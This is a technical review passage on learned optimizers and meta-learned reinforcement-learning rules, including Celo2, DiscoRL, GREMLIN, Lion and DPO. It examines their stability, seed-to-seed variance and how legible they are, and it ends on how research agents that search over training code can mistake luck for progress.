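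Orthogonalisation restricts the network further. Any matrix stretches some inputs more than others, and orthogonalisation makes these stretches roughly equal while keeping the directions. In the same layer at the peak step size, a single update with rescaling alone could change the output by up to 3.5 percent of the input's length, if the whole update were concentrated in one direction. Adding orthogonalisation makes the change about 0.13 percent for every input.

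The updates never shrink by themselves, so a run can settle only if the user lowers η, following a schedule that is also hand-written. So in *Celo2*, people control how far the model moves and when it slows down, and the learned part controls only the direction.

That learned part may add little. Moudgil and colleagues compared Muon, which orthogonalises momentum, with a version of *Celo2* that differs only in orthogonalising the learned network's output instead. On the 124-million-parameter language model, *Celo2* was ahead for most of the run, even though its network had never been trained on text tasks. But the two effectively tied at the end, with a loss of 3.35588 for *Celo2* and 3.35636 for Muon. The difference is about one-seventeenth of the standard deviation between seeds in the 300-million-parameter language models described earlier.

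### Runs of 250,000 updates

Choi and colleagues restrict the network differently in their paper of October 2026. Their rule divides a model's parameters into groups of at most 256 and stores several averages of each group's past gradients. The network chooses only how to mix them:

update = −s · (a₁S₁ + a₂S₂ + … + a_H S_H)

Each S is the average gradient over one stretch of the past, the weights a are positive and add up to 1, and the scale s lies between 0 and 2. An update is therefore at most twice as large as the largest stored average. This guarantee is weaker than the one in *Celo2* because the limit rises when the gradients grow. On a steep enough loss, even steps of twice the gradient would diverge.

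The way the rule stores the past helps it cope with long runs. It keeps one average for each stretch of past steps. The most recent stretch covers one step, the next two, then four, and so on, so six stretches cover 63 steps and eighteen cover 262,143. The outer loop trained the rule on runs of 160 steps with six stretches, and Choi and colleagues then used it for 250,000 updates with eighteen. This run was about 1,560 times longer, but the network had only three times as many averages to mix. On runs of ordinary length, keeping just six stretches worked about as well, so the distant past may not matter much.

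The table gives the final losses of two small language models after 250,000 updates, with the standard deviation over three seeds. In the middle column, Adam updates the embeddings and output layer, and the learned rule updates the rest.

| Model | Learned rule alone | Learned rule with Adam | Adam alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Tiny | 3.544 ± 0.201 | 3.404 ± 0.057 | 3.736 ± 0.043 |
| GPT-Tiny | 4.199 ± 0.027 | 4.185 ± 0.032 | 4.185 ± 0.028 |

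No run diverged. On BERT-Tiny, the learned rule alone did better than Adam on average, but its spread across seeds was almost five times as large, and it beat Adam on only two of the three seeds. Using Adam for the embeddings and output layer removed most of the extra spread. Adam was then training around nine-tenths of the model, because by a rough count BERT-Tiny's two transformer layers hold only 0.4 million of its 4.4 million parameters.

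The evidence that the learned part caused the spread is weak. With three seeds each, two equally variable rules would differ by a factor this large about 9 percent of the time. There was no such difference on GPT-Tiny. In shorter BERT-Tiny runs, Adam had a standard deviation of 0.194 after tuning, compared with 0.187 for the learned rule alone.

Choi and colleagues also trained BERT-Base, which is about 25 times larger than BERT-Tiny, for 100,000 updates. The learned rule, again with Adam's help, tied with Adam at a loss of 7.410. This is far worse than the losses on BERT-Tiny, which suggests that neither rule trained BERT-Base properly. The tie is therefore weak evidence that the learned rule works on large models.

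### Less freedom or better training?

On an optimistic reading, these results show that learned rules can be as predictable as hand-written ones. *Celo2* stayed stable far outside its meta-training range, and VeLO varied no more between repeats than common hand-written rules. The learned part can even keep a run stable. Choi and colleagues trained an image transformer with the scale s fixed at 1 and compared the network's weights for the stored averages with equal weights. All three runs with the network's weights finished, while all three with equal weights diverged.

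On the other reading, learned rules become predictable only as people design more of the update by hand. STAR added a hand-written step, *Celo2* removed the step size from the learned rule's control, and both *Celo2* and the rule of Choi and colleagues use Adam for some layers. VeLO, in which the learned rule controls the most, also has the clearest failures on large models and long runs.

The second reading fits the evidence on stability better, because the limits on *Celo2*'s updates hold for any network, even an untrained one. But the size of the learned part matters less than what it controls. Choi and colleagues' network has 37,389 parameters but can do little more than mix old gradients, while the rule that diverged in Harrison and colleagues' tests has only 197.

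Better meta-training also matters. Task augmentation reduced *Celo2*'s loss four times as much as rescaling the updates, and it took no control away from the network. A simpler version of *Celo2*, without orthogonalisation or Adam, also trained the 124-million-parameter language model stably, though it reached a higher loss and its updates still had a fixed size. Hand-written limits can prevent a runaway, but meta-training still has to find a rule that learns well within them.

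Training can also be stable without its final loss being predictable. With hand-written rules, researchers have predicted the losses of large models from small runs. Moudgil and colleagues trained language models of three sizes with *Celo2* but did not use the smaller two to predict the loss of the largest. The largest also saw only half as much text per parameter as the others, so the three losses would not fall on a single simple scaling curve.

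## Learned rules in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a model that learns from rewards. Its *policy* gives the probability of each action in each situation, and the learning rule makes well-rewarded actions more likely. The agent's next batch of data depends on its current policy, whereas an image classifier gets the same photographs whatever its learning rule does. A small difference between two runs can therefore change the data the agents receive as well as what they learn from it.

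Suppose a machine has two levers. The first always pays 0.5. The second pays 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing, for an average of 0.6. An agent pulls the second lever until its average payout falls below 0.5, then switches to the first for good. Its wins minus its losses form a random walk that starts at zero, and the agent switches if the walk ever reaches −1, which happens with probability 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds. So two-thirds of runs end up on the worse lever and the rest stay on the better one forever, even though the runs differ only in their random numbers. If the agent learned from a long record of pulls on both levers instead, nearly every run would find the better one.

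The outer loop has a similar problem. A change in φ, the parameters of the learning rule, changes the policy and so the data for every later update. For a policy with parameters θₖ after k updates, the exact meta-gradient of its expected reward is the average over many runs of

[ Σⱼ (dθⱼ/dφ) · ∇ log p(Dⱼ) + (dθₖ/dφ) · ∇ log p(τ) ] · R(τ)

Here Dⱼ is the batch of experience the agent collected with parameters θⱼ, τ is a new episode, R(τ) is its total reward, and p is the probability of the experience under the policy at that time. The last term accounts for the effect of φ on the current policy. The sum over all earlier batches accounts for the effect of φ on the data, and has no counterpart when the data are fixed.

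The probability of a batch D is a product over its episodes, so ∇ log p(D) is a sum with one random term per episode. Vuorio, Beck and colleagues (2022) point out in *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients* that most algorithms leave this sum out, which biases the meta-gradient. Including it adds noise. The terms average to zero, but their sum is typically ten times as large for 100 episodes as for one, so larger batches, which normally reduce noise, increase it here.

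In the experiments, the corrected meta-gradient led the outer loop to better settings but had higher variance, sometimes higher than that of evolution strategies. None of the methods tested was good enough to train a complicated rule over long runs.

### Rules that change during the run

Some outer loops work within a single run and adjust the rule while the agent is learning. Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, did this for two settings that determine what the agent tries to maximise. An agent's updates usually aim at a *return* such as

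R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … + γⁿ⁻¹Rₙ + γⁿ v(Sₙ)

where each R is a reward and v(Sₙ) is the agent's own estimate of the rewards still to come after step n. The discount γ determines how far ahead the agent looks. It multiplies a reward 100 steps away by 0.37 if γ is 0.99, and by 0.61 if γ is 0.995. A second setting, λ, determines how much the return relies on actual rewards and how much on the agent's estimates.

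The method repeats three steps:

1. Update the agent on one batch of experience, using the current γ and λ.
2. Test the updated agent on the next batch, using fixed reference values of γ and λ.
3. Calculate how the test result depends on γ and λ through the update, and move them in the direction that improves it.

An exact calculation in step 3 would involve the product of Jacobians since the start of the run. Xu and colleagues kept a running total of direct effects instead:

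z ← μz + ∂f/∂φ

Here f is the update, φ stands for γ and λ, and μ controls how fast older effects fade. The Atari experiments used μ = 0, so the outer loop included only the effect of the latest update. This avoids a product of Jacobians that could explode, but it introduces the bias of a one-step truncation.

According to *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021), most methods of this kind differentiate through only one update. *One Step at a Time* (2021) measured the effect of differentiating through more updates in a small simulated process. It averaged 2,048 meta-gradients at each point and used a meta-gradient through 40 updates as the standard of accuracy. Meta-gradients through more updates had less bias but more variance, and the extra variance could make the agent perform worse.

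Changing the rule during a run can also disrupt other parts of the agent. If γ rises from 0 to 1, for example, the agent's estimates v become wrong because they were trained to predict only immediate rewards. Xu and colleagues dealt with this by giving the current γ and λ to the agent as inputs. On 57 Atari games, the median score was 212 percent of human performance when γ was not adapted, 183 percent when it was adapted without these inputs, and 268 percent when it was adapted with them.

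The table gives median scores for different hand-picked values of the discount γ. The agent uses this value throughout if γ is fixed, and as the reference value in step 2 if γ adapts.

| Settings that adapt | Hand-picked discount 0.99 | Hand-picked discount 0.995 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 144% | 212% |
| λ | 157% | 214% |
| γ | 233% | 268% |
| γ and λ | 222% | 293% |

Adapting γ raised the scores, but they still depended on a hand-picked discount. Raising that discount from 0.99 to 0.995 added 68 points to the median score when nothing adapted, 35 when γ adapted and 71 when both settings did. When the games started in a different way, the gains were 65, 5 and 45 points. Online adaptation reduced the dependence in three of four comparisons. These medians come without a spread across seeds, so the smaller differences may be noise.

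The outer loop behaved as expected on a problem with a known answer. Xu and colleagues built a ten-step process that alternated between small, reliable rewards and pure noise, and let γ take a different value in each state. The best γ is high after a reliable reward and low after a noisy one, and the method learned this pattern in an experiment with ten seeds.

Researchers have since let more of the rule change during the run. In *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (2020), a neural network learns the target of the updates. In 2021, Flennerhag and colleagues proposed *bootstrapped meta-learning* to take more updates into account without a longer product of Jacobians. The agent makes a few updates with the current rule and then continues for several more. The outer loop uses the later agent as a target and changes φ so that the first few updates would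 have brought the agent closer to it. It differentiates only through those first updates. But the target comes largely from the rule that the outer loop is meant to improve, so a poor rule can produce a poor target. Vuorio and colleagues also list this method among those that ignore the effect of φ on the data.

It is hard to say which of these methods is most predictable. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a severe lack of comparisons between ways of meta-learning such algorithms.

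### DiscoRL

DiscoRL (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) produces a frozen rule that can train new agents. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) introduced its forerunner, a rule learned entirely in toy environments that still had some success on Atari games.

A learned optimizer turns a gradient into a change in the parameters. DiscoRL's network works at an earlier step, where it produces the targets for the agent's training. It takes the agent's actions, rewards and predictions as input, and outputs better action probabilities and new values for the predictions. Many of these predictions have no assigned meaning, so the outer loop can determine how they are used. An ordinary optimizer such as Adam then moves the agent's outputs towards the targets. Since the network does not take the game's screen as input, the same rule can train agents on games with different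 images and controls.

This arrangement limits the harm that one bad target can do. Suppose the agent gives an action a probability of 0.2 and the target is 0.5. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for probabilities, the gradient for that action's score is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. Whatever the target, this gradient stays between −1 and 1, and Adam then changes each parameter by roughly the learning rate. As in *Celo2*, the hand-written parts control how far the model moves in each update, but they can't prevent the network from setting bad targets thousands of times in a row.

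The network began with random weights. A large population of agents learned from it at the same time, each in its own game, and the outer loop used their performance to calculate a meta-gradient for the shared network. Oh and colleagues used 57 Atari games to learn the first rule, Disco57, and added games from two other collections, ProcGen and DMLab-30, for the second, Disco103. The best version of Disco57 appeared after about 600 million steps per game, or 34 billion in total. Learning Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 TPU cores.

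*GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) follows the DiscoRL procedure on a smaller scale and describes how to limit the effect of exploding meta-gradients. The outer loop shortens any agent's meta-gradient that is longer than 1, computes a separate Adam update for each agent, and averages these updates over 32 agents. An agent whose meta-gradient becomes a million times too large therefore still contributes only about a thirty-second of the combined update, and it doesn't affect the other agents' running averages. But shortening a gradient doesn't change its direction, which may be meaningless if the run was chaotic.

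Oh and colleagues also made the agents, games and outer loop fully deterministic so they could repeat a discovery run exactly. This makes errors easier to find, but an exact repeat doesn't show what a different seed would produce.

Disco57 scored 13.86 on Atari and beat earlier hand-designed rules, according to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026). The score is an average on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player. Like *Celo*'s average score, it leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results, which can hide failures. The rule was also discovered on these same games, so the score is a poor test of extrapolation.

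The tests on unfamiliar games are more informative. Oh and colleagues tested Disco57 on ProcGen and DMLab-30, and both rules on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, which have very different images and controls. The rules matched or beat the best existing methods in several cases. They also worked for agents with many more parameters than those in the discovery runs, and rules discovered on a larger and more varied set of games performed better. A learned rule can therefore work well in conditions far from those of its meta-training, but good scores on new games do not show that anyone could have predicted them.

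### Seed spread on six games

Gaspard's experiment directly compares the seed spread of learned and hand-written rules. The GREMLIN rule has the same design as DiscoRL's, but it was trained on sixteen artificial games in which random neural networks determined the rewards and how the state changed. Its discovery run used 225 million steps, less than 1 percent of Disco57's total.

Gaspard froze the rule and used it to train new agents on six games designed by people. Two of them are Acrobot, in which the agent swings a jointed pendulum upwards, and LunarLander, in which it lands a spacecraft. The other four are Atari games, in which the agent reads the console's 128 bytes of memory instead of the screen. For each game, Gaspard trained five agents with GREMLIN, five with Disco103, five with DQN, a well-known hand-written method, and five with GREMLIN's network before any meta-training. Each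 agent trained for 4 million steps and then played 100 test episodes. The table gives the mean score and standard deviation for each group of five agents.

| Game | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −498.7 ± 1.0 | −227.1 ± 152.7 | −97.2 ± 3.4 | −82.5 ± 2.9 |
| LunarLander | −184.6 ± 10.8 | 47.4 ± 22.6 | 93.7 ± 24.7 | 188.2 ± 73.9 |
| Breakout | 1.42 ± 0.11 | 3.48 ± 2.82 | 1.55 ± 0.52 | 9.18 ± 1.09 |
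| Space Invaders | 150.0 ± 6.5 | 178.1 ± 138.7 | 219.8 ± 56.9 | 297.1 ± 45.7 |
| Qbert | 160.8 ± 10.3 | 281.9 ± 133.1 | 873.6 ± 466.5 | 409.0 ± 115.6 |
| Seaquest | 74.9 ± 3.4 | 189.5 ± 26.3 | 440.5 ± 93.9 | 388.5 ± 185.1 |

Disco103's standard deviation is larger than DQN's on three games and smaller on three. GREMLIN's is larger than DQN's on four.

Most of these differences could be due to chance. If scores follow a bell curve, two equally variable rules with five agents each would have standard deviations that differ by a factor of more than 3.1 about one time in twenty. Disco103 differs from DQN by that much only on Qbert, where its spread is four times as large. GREMLIN does so on three games, but in inconsistent directions. Its spread is 52 times DQN's on Acrobot, but less than a third of DQN's on LunarLander and a seventh on Seaquest.

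The spread in scores also depends on how much the agents learn. The untrained rule has the smallest standard deviation on all six games, because agents that learn almost nothing all end up with similar scores. Disco103's standard deviation on Breakout is half of DQN's for the same reason, since its mean score there is barely higher than the untrained rule's. Dividing each standard deviation by the mean improvement over the untrained rule raises the number of games on which Disco103 varies more than DQN from three to four.

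On two games, GREMLIN's large standard deviations come from agents that failed outright. Four of its five Acrobot agents learned to reach the goal, and the fifth accounts for nearly all of the spread. On Space Invaders, three agents scored between 271 and 284, close to DQN's mean, while the other two scored 19 and 34, far below the untrained rule's score. No agent came near the mean of 178. As with the two levers, forecasting the probability of each outcome is more useful than forecasting the mean. Two failures in five runs, however, are compatible with a true failure rate from about 5 to 85 percent.

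Tuning is another difficulty. All the learned rules used Adam with a learning rate of 0.01, while DQN used 0.0003 and a different schedule of updates and exploration. Gaspard acknowledges that an unsuitable learning rate or too small an agent can hold back a good rule. Disco103 was also discovered using large agents that learned from images for up to 200 million steps, but here it trained small agents on memory contents for 4 million. Better tuning might change the spread for either Disco103 or DQN.

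The five seeds repeat only the inner loop. GREMLIN comes from a single discovery run, which Gaspard says cannot show how reliably discovery succeeds.

GREMLIN also shows that a rule's performance on familiar games can lead to far too optimistic predictions about other games. On four artificial games that Gaspard kept out of the discovery run, it covered 96 percent of the distance from random play to DQN's score. On the six games designed by people, it covered between 19 and 65 percent of the distance from the untrained rule to DQN. Gaspard suggests several possible reasons for the difference. For example, the artificial games give a reward at every step and always last 128 steps, whereas an Acrobot agent has to build up momentum before it can reach its goal.

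Early scores were sometimes misleading too. After 500,000 steps on Acrobot, GREMLIN's agents had a mean score of −499, about the same as the untrained rule's final score, yet most of them later learned the task. Disco103's mean on Qbert rose from 327 to 874 between 500,000 and 4 million steps. DQN, which uses a hand-designed rule, also improved late, with its mean on LunarLander rising from 76 to 188 over the same period.

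### Small disturbances and long-range forecasts

Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, tested how disturbances spread when two agents learn together. Each agent's behaviour is part of the data the other learns from, so a small change in one can change the other, which can then affect the first. They compared Disco103 with MAPPO, a standard hand-written method for teams of agents, on two simulated tasks. In one, the agents fly in formation and can shelter each other from the wind. In the other, they navigate to separate goals.

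The experiment went as follows:

1. Train a pair of agents for 65,656 steps and make two copies of the pair.
2. Shift the first agent's action probabilities by about 0.01, in opposite directions in the two copies. For 928 steps, only the partner learns.
3. Remove the shift. For another 928 steps, only the first agent learns, alongside its changed partner.
4. Measure how far apart the first agent's two policies are, as a fraction of the original difference in behaviour.

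Luo and Li then repeated this with the partner restored to its original state before step 3. The difference between the two results is the part of the disturbance that came back through the partner's learning.

That part was smaller with Disco103 than with MAPPO, by 0.23 on the formation task (95 percent interval 0.12 to 0.37) and by 0.33 on navigation (0.22 to 0.45). It was smaller in all 24 matched sets of runs, twelve per task, so the direction of the effect is well supported for these two tasks at this point in training.

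Its cause is less clear. Disco103 learns partly from stored experience, which dilutes a recent disturbance, while MAPPO learns only from fresh data. Disco103 also learned more slowly. On navigation, its teams were far behind MAPPO's after 131,080 steps and drew slightly ahead only after about a million. A rule that changes the policy slowly will pass on less of any disturbance, whether or not it is more predictable in the long run. Luo and Li note that they compared two complete learning systems, which differ in more than the update rule.

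The test is also narrower than Kwok and colleagues' disturbance experiment, which followed networks to the end of training. Here the disturbance and the response together lasted 1,856 steps, and the main result covers only the part of the effect that travelled through the partner. That result doesn't show that Disco103 is less sensitive in general. Luo and Li call their main findings "laws", which is too strong a word for findings about small teams in a few simulated tasks.

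Their other experiment tested whether this early response helps forecast how well an agent will do much later with unfamiliar partners. They built a forecasting formula from 32 runs, using five early measurements such as the team's score and the agent's score with other partners. They then made a second version that also used the response to the disturbance. They fixed both versions before testing them on 48 new runs of about a million steps, which makes this a proper test of extrapolation. The extra input did not improve the forecasts. The change in squared error was close to zero on the formation task, and on navigation the forecasts became slightly worse, if anything.

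Luo and Li suggest that short-term responses and long-term results are related non-linearly. A simpler explanation is that the early measurement was mostly noise. When they repeated it on the same agents, the correlation between repeats on the formation task was 0.12 for Disco103 and 0.66 for MAPPO. On navigation, the correlations were −0.07 and 0.06. A single measurement with a repeat correlation of 0.12 can account for at most about 12 percent of the variation in any later result. So the measurement could separate Disco103 from MAPPO on average, but in three of the four cases it could barely distinguish between runs under the same rule. For MAPPO on the formation task, it was fairly repeatable but reduced the forecast error by only 0.4 percent.

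## Whether people can read a learned rule

Luo and Li tried to forecast an agent's long-term results by measuring its early behaviour. Another approach is to work out from the rule itself what it will do. The difficulty depends partly on the form of the rule, which can be a network, a short formula or a computer program.

### Inside a trained network

Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, took apart learned optimizers whose only input was the gradient. A recurrent network with memory h handled each parameter x separately:

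hₖ₊₁ = F(hₖ, gₖ)

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + w · hₖ₊₁

Meta-training determined both F and w. Ordinary momentum has the same structure, but its memory is a single number. The four tasks were linear regression, a two-parameter test function with a curved valley, a small classifier of points in a plane, and a digit classifier with 82,250 parameters. On each task, the best learned optimizer beat carefully tuned momentum, RMSProp and Adam.

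The first tool was a plot of the change in a parameter against the gradient, with the optimizer's memory held fixed. Gradient descent gives a straight line whose slope depends on the learning rate. Momentum shifts the line up or down, and gradient clipping flattens its ends. The learned optimizers' plots showed both the shift and the flattened ends.

The second tool treats the memory as a dynamical system. If the gradient stays at zero, the memory settles at a fixed point, where F no longer changes it. Near that point F is almost linear, and the memory splits into components that each follow

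vₖ₊₁ = βvₖ + αg + constant

Apart from the constant, this is momentum with learning rate α. β is an eigenvalue of the Jacobian of F, which describes only the optimizer's memory, not the whole training run. With β = 0.9, a component retains 35 percent of a gradient's effect after ten steps. The optimizer for the curved valley relied mainly on one component, while the digit optimizer used several.

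Fixed points also explained two other behaviours. On linear regression and digits, the memory starts away from its fixed point and drifts towards it even without a gradient. This drift changes the slope of the plot, so the learning rate rises and then falls. When large gradients persist, they pull the memory towards other fixed points, where the slope is shallower and the steps are therefore smaller. RMSProp also takes smaller steps after large gradients, but it uses a running average of squared gradients.

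Maheswaranathan and colleagues could not explain some of the optimizers' behaviour. In the digit optimizer, the update grows with the gradient up to a point and then shrinks. Optimizers from several random seeds all learned this, but the researchers found no purpose for it. The digit optimizer also used different learning rates for different layers, but the evidence for how it distinguished them is only correlational. The researchers say they lack a "holistic picture" of how the mechanisms fit together, and they did not use their findings to predict results on new tasks.

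Their most complete explanation is of an optimizer for linear regression. A single component reproduced its behaviour almost exactly, and that component's α and β matched the best settings for momentum. But this optimizer had not yet learned anything new, since it performed no better than momentum and overtook it only with further meta-training.

### From a network to a formula

A formula can sometimes replace the network. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Symbolic Learning to Optimize*, recorded a recurrent optimizer's inputs and outputs and had a program search for formulas that reproduced them. One result, slightly rearranged, was

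change in x = −0.013 · e^(−0.835 asinh t) · erf(sinh gₜ + c₀ tanh gₜ + … + c₁₉ tanh gₜ₋₁₉)

The function erf always lies between −1 and 1, so the factors before it cap the size of the step. The cap is about 0.00016 at step 100 and 0.000003 at step 10,000. Added up, the caps mean that no parameter can move more than 0.2 in the first 10,000 steps. A reader can therefore predict that this rule will fail on a model whose weights have to move further. It would be very hard to predict this from the weights of the original network.

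Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022), in *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, found a formula by hand. They started from PPO, a standard hand-written rule for reinforcement learning. Let r be an action's new probability divided by its old one, and let A be its *advantage*, meaning how much better it is than the policy's average action. The update maximises the average of

rA − f(r, A)

where f, the *drift function*, penalises large changes to the policy. With a common setting, PPO's f cancels any gain from raising r above 1.2 for a good action or lowering it below 0.8 for a bad one.

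Lu and colleagues replaced f with a network of 1,152 weights that started close to PPO's version. Evolution strategies then trained it on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. They called the result Learnt Policy Optimisation (LPO). Since f depends only on r and A, they could draw the whole function as a single picture. They identified two main patterns in it and wrote a formula with the same patterns, which they called Discovered Policy Optimisation (DPO):

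f = max(0, x − 2 tanh(x/2)), where x = (r − 1)A, if A ≥ 0

f = max(0, y − 0.6 tanh(y/0.6)), where y = A log r, if A < 0

The derivative of rA − f with respect to r measures how strongly the rule pushes an action's probability up or down. Once a good action's probability has doubled, the upward push is 0.79 if its advantage is 1, but only 0.54 if its advantage is 3. The rule pushes less on the action that looks better, which makes sense because extreme advantages may be errors in the agent's estimates. For a bad action with an advantage of −1, the rule lowers the probability to about 56 percent of its old value. If the probability falls further, the rule pushes it back up, so the agent still tries the action occasionally.

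The formula, DPO, performed as well as the learned network, LPO, and both beat PPO on most of the simulated robots, over ten seeds and without new tuning. Their results also varied less between runs than PPO's. The formula leaves out some sharp features that the network had consistently learned near r = 1, but adding them did not improve performance. However, the learned rule may have adapted to details of the PPO code that Lu and colleagues built it on.

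This success depended on having only two underlying inputs, since nobody could draw a function of 20 inputs in one picture. Lu and colleagues kept the number small partly so that they could analyse the result.

### Lion, line by line

A search can also work on programs directly. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) started with the code of AdamW and repeatedly inserted, deleted or altered lines, keeping the versions that trained small models best. The search used about 3,000 TPU-days and led to the Lion optimizer. The table shows one Lion step for a weight w = 0.5 with momentum m = 0.2, gradient g = −3, weight decay λ = 1 and learning rate η = 0.0001.

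| Line | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| c = 0.9m + 0.1g | Mix the momentum with the new gradient | −0.12 |
| u = sign(c) | Keep only the sign | −1 |
| m ← 0.99m + 0.01g | Update the momentum for the next step | 0.168 |
| d = λw | Calculate the weight decay | 0.5 |
| u ← u + d | Add it to the update | −0.5 |
| u ← ηu | Apply the learning rate | −0.00005 |

The training loop then subtracts u from w, which gives 0.50005.

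A reader can predict several things from these lines. Doubling every gradient, past and present, does not change the update, because the sign of c stays the same. Apart from weight decay, every weight moves by exactly η (unless c is zero). Such updates are usually larger than Adam's, so Lion should need a lower learning rate. In the three examples that Chen and colleagues list, Lion's learning rate was a tenth of that used with AdamW or a similar rule.

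Researchers found other properties only through experiments. On one image transformer, Lion worked best with batches of 4,096 images and AdamW with batches of 256. Lion reached 80.8 percent accuracy on ImageNet and AdamW 80.1 percent, but versions of Lion that used the same mixing rate in the first and third lines of its code reached only 79.5 and 79.9 percent. A reader could not tell from the code that such a small change would make Lion less accurate than AdamW.

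The program was much harder to read when it first came out of the search. About 70 percent of the lines in a typical program at that stage had no effect on its output. After software removed such lines, the program still contained an arcsine and a hyperbolic cosine, and calculated the sign of m by dividing m by √(m²). Chen and colleagues simplified the rest by hand.

The version of Lion that people read and use differs slightly from the rule that the search found. The original program updated its momentum in two stages, with constants 0.899 and 1.109. Their product is about 0.997, so the momentum kept 99.7 percent of its value at each step and had a memory of about 330 steps. Chen and colleagues rounded the constants to 0.9 and 1.1, whose product is 0.99, so Lion's memory is about 100 steps. Research agents now write optimizers as code too, and *OPTScientist* (2026) lists "poor auditability"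 among the problems of unrestricted code search.

### The price of legibility

Goldie and colleagues compared networks, formulas and code on the same reinforcement-learning problems. They first trained networks with evolution strategies or meta-gradients. They then trained other networks, either the same size or with layers half as wide, to imitate the first ones, and searched for formulas that also imitated them. Finally, they started from a hand-written rule and had a language model, o3-mini, repeatedly propose new code based on how earlier code scored.

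They meta-trained most of the rules on either Ant or four simplified Atari games. The tests covered ten environments, including other simulated robots and a survival game, with 16 seeds each. The grades in the table are their own.

| Way of finding the rule | Legibility | Ability to handle complex rules |
|---|---|---|
| Train a network | Bad | Best |
| Imitate it with another network | Bad | Good |
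| Imitate it with a formula | Medium | Bad |
| Have a language model write code | Good | Medium |

The results depended on how many inputs the rule had. For LPO's drift function, the language model's code did worst in the environments used for meta-training but best in the others. The code also did best for a simple optimizer with eight inputs. For OPEN, an optimizer with about 20 inputs, both the code and the formulas failed badly. OPEN's inputs include the stage of training, the depth of the layer and how inactive a neuron is, and the language model did not use them properly.

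In a recurrent version of OPEN, the code did better than the network in unfamiliar environments, but it used a learning rate tuned separately for each environment. The code was easy to read largely because it closely resembled Adam, which people already knew and which the language model had started from.

In this comparison, choosing a legible rule therefore sacrifices little performance when the rule needs only a few familiar inputs, and much more when it needs many. But each rule comes from a single meta-training seed, so another seed might change the ranking. Goldie and colleagues also graded legibility by their own judgement and did not test whether readers could predict what a rule would do.

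### Diagnosing failures and forecasting results

Even when people can read a rule perfectly, they can't always predict a whole run from it, because the rule describes only one step. The one-line cubic map produces chaos, while *Celo2*, which contains a neural network, trained an image transformer steadily for 50,000 steps.

Reading is more useful once something has gone wrong. The formula that imitated OPEN on Ant is roughly

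output = −0.00041 − 0.00014 · b · (random noise)

where b always lies between 0.76 and 1. It ignores the current gradient, and past gradients affect only the amount of noise. Every parameter therefore gets the same constant push at every step, whatever the data, which explains why the formula failed.

The language model's code for OPEN on Ant also has a visible flaw. It divides the update by a neuron's activity measure plus 0.0000001, so a measure of zero would make the update ten million times larger. The code for the Atari games also failed, though it never divides by less than 1, so this flaw cannot explain all the failures. Reading the code gives researchers a specific possible cause, which they still have to test.

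Defenders of readable rules can reply that mathematicians can analyse them, and so predict things that nobody would see by reading alone. Lion is a good example. Eight months after its publication, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization*, showed that Lion minimises the loss under the condition that no weight exceeds 1/λ in size. Part of the argument takes only two lines. The sign contributes at most η to each step, so as long as ηλ is below 1,

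|new w| ≤ (1 − ηλ)|w| + η

If |w| is at most 1/λ, the right-hand side is at most 1/λ − η + η = 1/λ, so a weight within the limit stays within it. A weight outside the limit moves towards it, and each step multiplies its excess over 1/λ by at most 1 − ηλ.

This forecast holds for any model, any data and any number of steps, but how tightly it limits the weights depends on λ. Chen, Liang and colleagues trained an image transformer with λ = 10, which limits every weight to 0.1. For a language model with 7.5 billion parameters, they used λ = 0.01, which gives a limit of 100, too high to matter in practice.

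The two-line argument uses only the sign, the weight decay and the learning rate, so the limit would still hold if an unreadable network calculated c in Lion's first line. Updates under *Celo2* also have a fixed size, and a similar argument shows that the root-mean-square size of the weights under *Celo2* is limited.

LPO has a guarantee of this kind too. *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2024) explains that the structure of LPO's network ensures that f meets the conditions of a theorem about policy improvement, whatever the weights are. Mathematical guarantees therefore need some readable structure, but the learned part inside it can remain opaque. The theorem assumes exact updates, which real agents only approximate.

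Proving stronger results requires using more of the rule's details. *Convergence Rate Analysis of LION* (2024) proved that Lion approaches a point that satisfies the basic conditions for a minimum within the weight limit. The bound on how far Lion is from meeting those conditions shrinks in proportion to 1/K^(1/4) over K steps, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many steps. But a network's loss can have many such points, and the theorem does not establish which one a run will approach or how low the loss will be there.

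## Research agents that search for training methods

The search that found Lion altered lines of code at random and kept the versions that trained best. A research agent replaces the random edits with proposals from a language model. It forms an outer loop with four steps:

1. Propose a change to the training code or its settings, usually after reading the results of earlier trials.
2. Train a model with the change.
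3. Read the score, such as the loss on held-out text.
4. Keep the change if the score beats the best so far, and discard it otherwise.

The agent may change the update rule, the model's architecture, the data or the schedule. It uses only the score, so it never differentiates through training, and there is no product of Jacobians to make a meta-gradient explode. Training's sensitivity still matters because it makes the score noisy.

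Evolution strategies also work from scores alone, but they combine many comparisons and change the rule a little at a time. Step 4 is a yes-or-no decision, often based on a single run, so an agent can mistake luck for progress. A search needs hundreds of runs, so each one has to use little compute, and the method that does best under those conditions may not do best with more compute.

### How luck looks like progress

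If an agent tries 100 changes and none of them makes any difference, the scores differ only by seed noise. If that noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best change will appear to improve the score by about 2.5σ. In the 300-million-parameter language models described earlier, σ was 0.0082, so the apparent gain would be about 0.021. If someone re-runs that change with a new seed, the expected gain is zero. The apparent gain grows with the number of changes tried, from about 1.5σ with 10 to 3.2σ with 1,000.

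Usually some changes really are better than others. If their true quality varies with standard deviation τ, the winner's apparent lead over the average is about

2.5 · √(σ² + τ²)

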